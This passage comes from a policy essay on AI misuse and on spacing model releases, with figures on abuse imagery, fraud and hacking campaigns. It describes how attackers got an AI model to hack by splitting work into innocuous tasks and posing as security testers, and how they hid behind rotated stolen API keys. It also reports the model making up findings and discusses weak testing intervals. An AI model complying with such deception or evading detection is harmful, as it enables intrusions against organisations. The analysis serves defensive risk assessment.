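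The operations did poorly partly because the companies often close an operation's accounts before it has built an audience. Anthropic says it stopped the French network early, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Even so, the 2023 cases were a fair guide to those of 2026, because a better model helps with writing, and most of these operations lacked readers.

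### Abuse images and videos

Image generators with public weights became widely available in 2022. One resulting harm is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The most useful counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

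The yearly total rose modestly, but the number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. If the yearly totals include all of these videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

The charity links the rise in videos to a large expansion of open-source video models in 2025. It also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A change in where they search could easily double a count, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 260-fold rise.

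The fall in still images is much harder to interpret. Offenders may have switched to video, analysts may have looked elsewhere, or the images may have become too realistic to recognise as AI-generated. Analysts identify AI-generated images by signs such as obvious mistakes or confirmation from the victim, as Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the count could fall while the misuse grows. Counting reports instead of images also shows a different trend. The number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

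A developer about to publish a video model at the start of 2025 would have had some warning. Thirteen videos showed that people were already trying to make such material, though nobody could have predicted thousands from so few. The still images were a better warning, because about 7,000 in a year made it clear that many people wanted this material. Misuse of image models therefore revealed the demand for video models, but not how good a video model had to be before offenders would adopt it.

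Better quality, open weights and easier tools arrived together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to misuse. Quality clearly improved. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes realistic full-motion video as commonplace, and analysts put 65 per cent of the videos in the most extreme legal category. The foundation also reports that offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, which is far easier when the weights are public. Easier tools probably brought in people who would never have run a model themselves. The foundation found the material on AI companion sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media.

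Open weights were probably the most important of the three for this misuse. With a hosted model of the same quality, offenders would have depended on a company with strong reasons to stop them. But the weights of image models had been public for more than two years before videos became common, so open weights alone were not enough.

### Fraud and cloned voices

The FBI counted AI-assisted fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint.

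The table compares these losses with all reported losses of the same kind. The overall figures by type of crime are from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The AI-related figures are from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI*.

| Fraud reported in 2025 | All losses | Losses with a reported link to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
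| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Fraudulent business emails and calls | $3 billion | over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | nearly $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Cloned voices account for a small part of the total. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money at once. Criminals also clone the voices of company managers, but the figure for businesses combines those calls with AI-written emails.

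The FBI thinks these numbers may be too low, because many victims never learn that a criminal used AI. The numbers may also include cases where AI played no part in the deception. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counted complaints that contained references to AI. Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the total, and someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from AI stocks might well mention AI in their complaint.

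One year of figures can't show whether weaker voice models had caused similar losses on a smaller scale. The FBI says callers used to pose mainly as grandchildren and now imitate a wider range of relatives and friends. Good voice clones may have made this possible, since a parent or spouse is harder to fool with a bad imitation, but the loss figures can't confirm it.

OpenAI's reports show more clearly how fraudsters use models for text. One network, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed the men on to Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to continue the conversation and press for larger and larger payments. The network's own messages suggest it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify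 either figure.

In Herley's account of the advance-fee scam, the long correspondence takes the most work, and in this case a chatbot handled some of it. People still took over for the stages that brought in the money. Developers who had monitored earlier models only for bulk phishing emails would have had little warning of this use, although one part of it was an easy task for a model. Another Cambodian operation, which posed as law firms to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud, used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

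### The espionage campaign of 2025

In early reports of hackers using language models, state-backed groups asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for help with their work but carried out the attacks themselves. By the summer of 2025, some attackers were giving models more to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write and run programs. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

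In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group went after about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

The attackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The copies mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack.

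Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it calculated the share. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result, so Claude's share of the hours was about 96 per cent. A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean a large uplift, because a well-funded state group could presumably have hired more hackers. The report shows that Claude saved the group labour, but not that the attacks would have been impossible without it.

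The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work or "secrets" that were already public. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the attackers had to check every claim. But they could check whether a password worked within seconds.

The report warrants some caution because it names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators look for the same group. Anthropic, which sells AI, also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that defenders need it.

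In October 2025, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). This is compatible with Anthropic's findings on GTG-1002. That campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, and it was new in how much of the work the model did with them. A developer watching only for new kinds of attack could have missed it.

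Earlier misuse gave some warning. In June 2025, about three months before GTG-1002, Anthropic found attackers directing Claude through intrusions, though people were much more involved than they were later. Reports of hackers using weaker models made it reasonable to expect more hacking with stronger ones, but they were little help in predicting when a model would carry out most of an attack.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. The typical account used the model for 16 different techniques in both halves,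 so the attackers were moving to riskier activities rather than using the model for a wider range of them.

Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could explain all of it only if the riskier accounts had become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to the low-risk ones, which is possible after a year of work on detecting them. Only 54 of the 832 attackers used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, so what GTG-1002 did was still unusual.

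### Human attackers in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was running attacks like GTG-1002's. The table compares GTG-1002 with three groups from the newer report.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | about 30 | A handful of intrusions |
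| GTG-20006, Russian spies | more than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-10007, Chinese speakers including two undergraduates | about 50 | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's live systems |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

In the most striking campaign, one activist broke into a third of the European political parties, media outlets and think tanks they targeted. The activist used Claude to develop a previously undocumented attack on the website software WordPress. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters worked even faster, taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work in that attack.

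Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases only partly support this. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, and the Russian group's methods match those of a well-known espionage unit. Nobody knows how much the activist could have done alone. The report shows that small teams can now do the work of large ones, but it has much less evidence about beginners.

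More autonomous attacks weren't always more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A developer that treated full automation as the sign of a dangerous attack would have underestimated these break-ins.

These cases are better documented than GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical traces for several of them, and in July Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods, hijacking hotel wifi to infect guests' devices.

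All the attackers in the cyber cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and attributes this partly to their safeguards. This does not show that attackers had no use for stronger models, since a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. If the model's weights had been public, the criminal could have downloaded them.

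### What the reports leave out

A company's reports don't cover what people do with downloaded weights or with a competitor's service. OpenAI saw how much this can leave out in the case of one user connected with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

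The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models, on the operation's own machines. OpenAI knows about those models only because somebody wanted help with the paperwork. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen would have had no record of the activity at all. (The campaign itself did badly. Videos attacking Takaichi had fewer than ten views each.)

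Skilled attackers can also hide on a hosted service. For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the passwords that customers' programs use to access a model, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. The activist's software also switched between keys to blend in with normal traffic. Companies have presumably missed some attackers who did this more carefully, and those are likely to be the most capable.

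The companies also publish only selected cases. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of just over 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. That rate reflects how many investigations OpenAI can publish more than how much misuse there is. A rise in published cases could come from a better model, a larger investigations team or a change in what the company finds interesting.

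Even a complete record of misuse would leave the cause of any change uncertain, because tools and prices change along with the models. Four in five of the attackers that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude Code, and several groups in 2026 ran PentAGI, a free program that organises AI agents to carry out an attack. GTG-1002 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference between GTG-1002 and those attackers to the software GTG-1002 had built around the model. Nobody has published a test of whether an older model with the same software could have done the same work. If it could, the danger increased when the software appeared rather than when the developer released a new model.

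Developers can learn more about misuse of their open-weight models when it leaves evidence that other people can find. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can count abuse videos without knowing who made them or on what machine, and researchers can trace fake news sites. Investigators can seldom tell from a stolen database which model, if any, helped the thief. A developer that publishes a model's weights might therefore have a good chance of noticing within a year that people use it to make abuse videos, but almost no chance of noticing that they use it for espionage.

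## How far apart release stages can be

A developer that can't count on noticing misuse can still limit the capability step, which is the difference in measured capability between one release stage and the next. To do this, the developer needs a unit of capability, a starting point and some idea of how quickly success at a harmful task rises with capability.

### Units for a capability step

A model's parameter count doesn't reflect anything the developer does after fixing the model's size. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same number of parameters. Yet if we read their benchmark scores as percentages of tasks solved, GLM-5.3's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 3.7 times as high as GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench and 1.6 times as high on CyberGym.

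Effective compute accounts for better training methods. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a K-fold increase means that a model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. It had no way to convert gains from fine-tuning into the same unit, so it counted those in calendar months. Effective compute is even harder for outsiders to measure because estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary so much. If a model is trained a year later with twice the compute, its effective compute is 6 times as large if the yearly gain is threefold and 20 times as large if the gain is tenfold.

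A general capability index, such as Epoch AI's, includes the gains from later training, but because it averages many skills, it can hide a sudden jump in one of them.

The length of task a model can complete is closer to what an attacker needs. If a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, as Ord assumes, doubling that length raises the success rate on any given task to the square root of its previous value, for example from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Task length suits work on a computer, but it is of little use for measuring laboratory work or fraud, where success depends on how a victim responds.

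Success on the harmful task is the most direct unit, but the score can jump with little warning. Testers also usually have to use a safe substitute for the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that scores on the substitute predict scores on similar tasks, for instance with an R² above 0.25. That threshold is low, since the substitute could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

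I would set the limit in task success and use effective compute only to plan the next training run.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives its current model 100 attempts at a simulated attack and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 per cent. More generally, the upper limit after n straight failures is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

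The developer wants the next model to succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. Assume that success follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues fitted to their hard tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))).

Here x is capability in the chosen unit, x₀ is the level at which half of all attempts succeed, and a is the slope. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal e^(a(x − x₀)), so a step of size d multiplies them by e^(ad). A success rate of 3 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.031, and 10 per cent to odds of 0.111. The odds can therefore rise by a factor of at most 3.6, which means that

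ad ≤ ln 3.6 ≈ 1.28.

The steeper the slope, the less extra compute this allows. If the odds rose in proportion to compute, as they roughly did for the questions in Persian, the developer could increase effective compute by a factor of 3.6. For three-digit subtraction, four times the compute multiplied the odds by about 27. With a slope that steep, the limit would be a factor of 1.7.

The developer will seldom know the slope, and it can't learn anything about it from a hundred failures by one model. If it has an estimate a with standard error s, a cautious choice is to use a + 1.64s instead, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval. If the estimate is the Persian slope, a standard error of a quarter of the slope reduces the permitted increase from 3.6 to 2.5 times, and a standard error of half the slope reduces it to 2.0 times. If the developer knows only that the slope is between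 those in the two examples, it has to use the steeper one.

More attempts allow a larger step, provided the model still fails them all.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | Permitted increase in compute, gentle slope | Permitted increase in compute, steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.06 times | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11 times | 2.7 times |
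| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37 times | 4.5 times |

Thirty attempts allow almost no gap between release stages. AISI's dozen attempts at Zero Energy were enough to show that GPT-6 Astra could succeed, but a dozen failures would have been consistent with a true success rate of 22 per cent. At Astra's median cost of $429 an attempt, 300 attempts would cost about $130,000, which a company that trains such models can afford.

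The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the developer spreads 100 attempts over five simulated networks, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given network, the 100 attempts count as only five trials. The upper limit is then 45 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

The 10 per cent limit is also adequate only against attackers who get very few tries. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, will succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of at least one success below 10 per cent, the success rate per attempt has to stay below about 0.5 per cent. The developer would need about 570 failed attempts in a row to show that its current model meets that standard.

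### What partial progress adds

Scores on individual steps can show which slope to expect. The table compares two invented attacks, each with five independent steps. In both, the odds of success on every step rise in proportion to compute.

| Attack | Success now | Success with four times the compute | Increase in compute that brings success to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 95%, one at 1.2% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 9.4 times |
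| Five steps at 40% | 1.0% | 20% | 2.6 times |

The model has a better than one-in-three chance of failing all 100 attempts at either attack, so counting only complete attacks would not distinguish the two. They behave differently because a step that already works has little room to improve. As long as the whole attack rarely succeeds, its slope is roughly the slope of a single step times the sum of the steps' failure rates, which is 1.2 for the first attack and 3.0 for the second.

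A developer that has tested only complete attacks should assume the second case. If it finds a single hard step instead, it can justify a much larger increase, but only if attackers can't do that step themselves.

### Fixed multiples of compute

Developers have tried fixed steps before, though for private tests rather than releases. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities before, during and after training, and to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

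Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google estimated that a model trained with six times the effective compute would be about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That makes sense if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, because compute then grows with the square of model size.

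The next table shows how far success could rise between tests under each rule, starting from the 3 per cent limit in the example.

| Increase in effective compute | Success rate, gentle slope | Success rate, steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI) | 6% | 14% |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 11% | 46% |
| 6 times (Google) | 16% | 69% |

None of the three intervals keeps success below 10 per cent on the steep slope. The companies knew that a model could change a lot between tests, and Anthropic and Google added a safety buffer between the level that triggers a warning and the level they were worried about.

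Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between its tests. In the worst case, a model tested just below a sixth of the dangerous level would not trigger the warning. After another fourfold increase, it would be at about two-thirds of that level, and the next test would trigger the warning. Google's buffer was the same size as its interval, so in the worst case its next test would come just as the model reached the dangerous level. Progress in fine-tuning over the same period could take the model past that level before the test.

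These buffers depended on knowing how many times more compute it would take to get from a tested model to a dangerous one. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods.

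The fourfold trigger lasted longer, but it no longer sets the schedule. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has relied on periodic risk reports, which it now promises every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

OpenAI and Google made similar changes. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, as well as updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. Publishing an existing model's weights may also require a new assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing each new frontier model before its first external deployment and checking later versions for material gains. Google can test more often, or lower the level that triggers a warning,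 if progress makes its buffer too small.

Testing each model catches capability gains that a compute trigger would miss. But outsiders can't check whether a step was too large if the limit is a phrase such as "significantly more capable". They could check if the developer published a limit on task success before training the next model.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a rule that is still a good guide for spacing releases. If a model was just below a dangerous level, the policy let the company's responsible officer limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

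### Starting from the best public weights

A new release helps attackers to the extent that it improves on the best model they can already download for the misuse in question, with any fine-tuning and tools they can add. That model may come from a different developer.

AISI's comparison put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Epoch AI estimated a lag of less than a year for open models that run on a personal computer, but larger open models matter more to a well-funded attacker. For a gap of 4 to 7 months, the table shows how large a step it would be to release an open-weight model as good as the best closed one.

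| Unit | Assumed pace | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | 15 points a year | 5 to 9 points |
| Effective compute | 9 times a year | 2.1 to 3.6 times |
| Length of cyber task | doubling every 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

Anthropic uses the ninefold pace as an illustration in its current policy, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling in a year. AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling in February 2026, and later models exceeded that estimate.

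Ord's formula implies that the newly published model would succeed 14 to 29 per cent of the time on a task that the best open model completes 3 per cent of the time. That is well above the limit in the example. A developer could not make the step smaller by first publishing a model weaker than existing open models.

By contrast, a developer that only matches the best open model takes no step at all, and may conclude that publication is harmless. Companies disagree about how far to accept this argument. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing level of risk, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Google now accepts that a release probably adds little risk if equally capable public models have few protections. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk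 system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risk has changed and announcing the adjustment.

The limit should stay fixed wherever the step starts. If the best open model already succeeds 9 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent limit allows the odds of success to rise by only 12 per cent.

### Objections to small steps

Small steps between releases achieve little when models are far below the point where they become useful for misuse. Most releases hardly advance on what is already available, and careful testing may make an extra stage unnecessary. If a model fails a task in all 1,000 independent attempts and still struggles with several separate parts of it, a developer has little reason to divide a modest increase in capability into smaller ones.

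Near the threshold, though, a modest improvement can make an attack worthwhile, and a developer can't withdraw published weights if its tests missed something. Even when OpenAI tries thoroughly to draw out a model's abilities, it treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later do with the model. Developers therefore have a reason to stop some way short of the threshold.

A developer can't choose a model's capability precisely before training it. The available forecasts for hard tasks are too rough, and Anthropic noted in 2023 that developers train models in "discrete sizes". But if the finished model is too large a step, the developer can publish an intermediate checkpoint first.

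An intermediate checkpoint is harder to assess than a finished model. It hasn't been through the later stages of training, so it may look weaker than it would if someone fine-tuned it. For this reason, Anthropic planned to fine-tune its half-trained models before testing them, and a developer should do the same before publishing a checkpoint.

A weaker fine-tune of the finished model works as an extra stage only if outsiders would find the missing training expensive to reproduce. Refusal training doesn't qualify, because Anthropic judged that attackers could almost certainly undo it for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Leaving out a long run of reinforcement learning is more promising, since attackers would have to do that training themselves. They might still get much of the benefit by distilling the full model if the developer offers it as a hosted service.

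Releasing models in small steps also takes time. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would require four releases if each multiplied it by 3.6, or nine if each multiplied it by 1.7. At three months per release, that would take 12 or 27 months, and competitors may publish stronger weights in the meantime.

Even those counts assume that every new model fails all 100 of its attempts. A model that succeeds five times in 100 could have a true success rate of just over 10 per cent. A developer that kept to its limit would not publish that model, and it could not continue the series without better defences, whatever spacing it chose.

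### When no practical spacing works

A small step between releases limits how much the next model can add to the earlier one. Misuse of the earlier model also has to become visible before the next release, or people's use of that model can't predict their use of the next one.

Spam, fake reviews and bulk propaganda can meet both conditions, because people can try them with weak models and investigators can count at least some of the results. Abuse imagery leaves evidence too, though the jump in videos in 2025 shows that a developer needs counts for each kind of output. For these misuses, stages several months apart can be informative if the developer doesn't greatly change the model's quality or ease of use between them.

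Targeted phishing and fraud are harder to trace to a model, because victims rarely know how much of the work it did. Smaller steps between release stages would help with these cases only if investigators could link them to particular models.

For skilled break-ins and espionage, I don't think any practical spacing between releases is enough. Under Ord's formula, success on a task rises from 3 to 10 per cent when the length of task a model can manage grows by half. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, the rise takes less than three months. If misuse takes a year on average to appear and half of it stays hidden, a developer has about an 11 per cent chance of noticing it within three months. The developer could wait longer between its own releases, but the best public weights would keep improving in the meantime.

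The risk of biological misuse is even harder to measure. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 11.5 per cent. With that result, a trial of this size can't show that even the existing models meet a 10 per cent limit, let alone the next ones. A developer also can't wait for evidence from real cases, because the first one it learns of might be an attack that kills many people.
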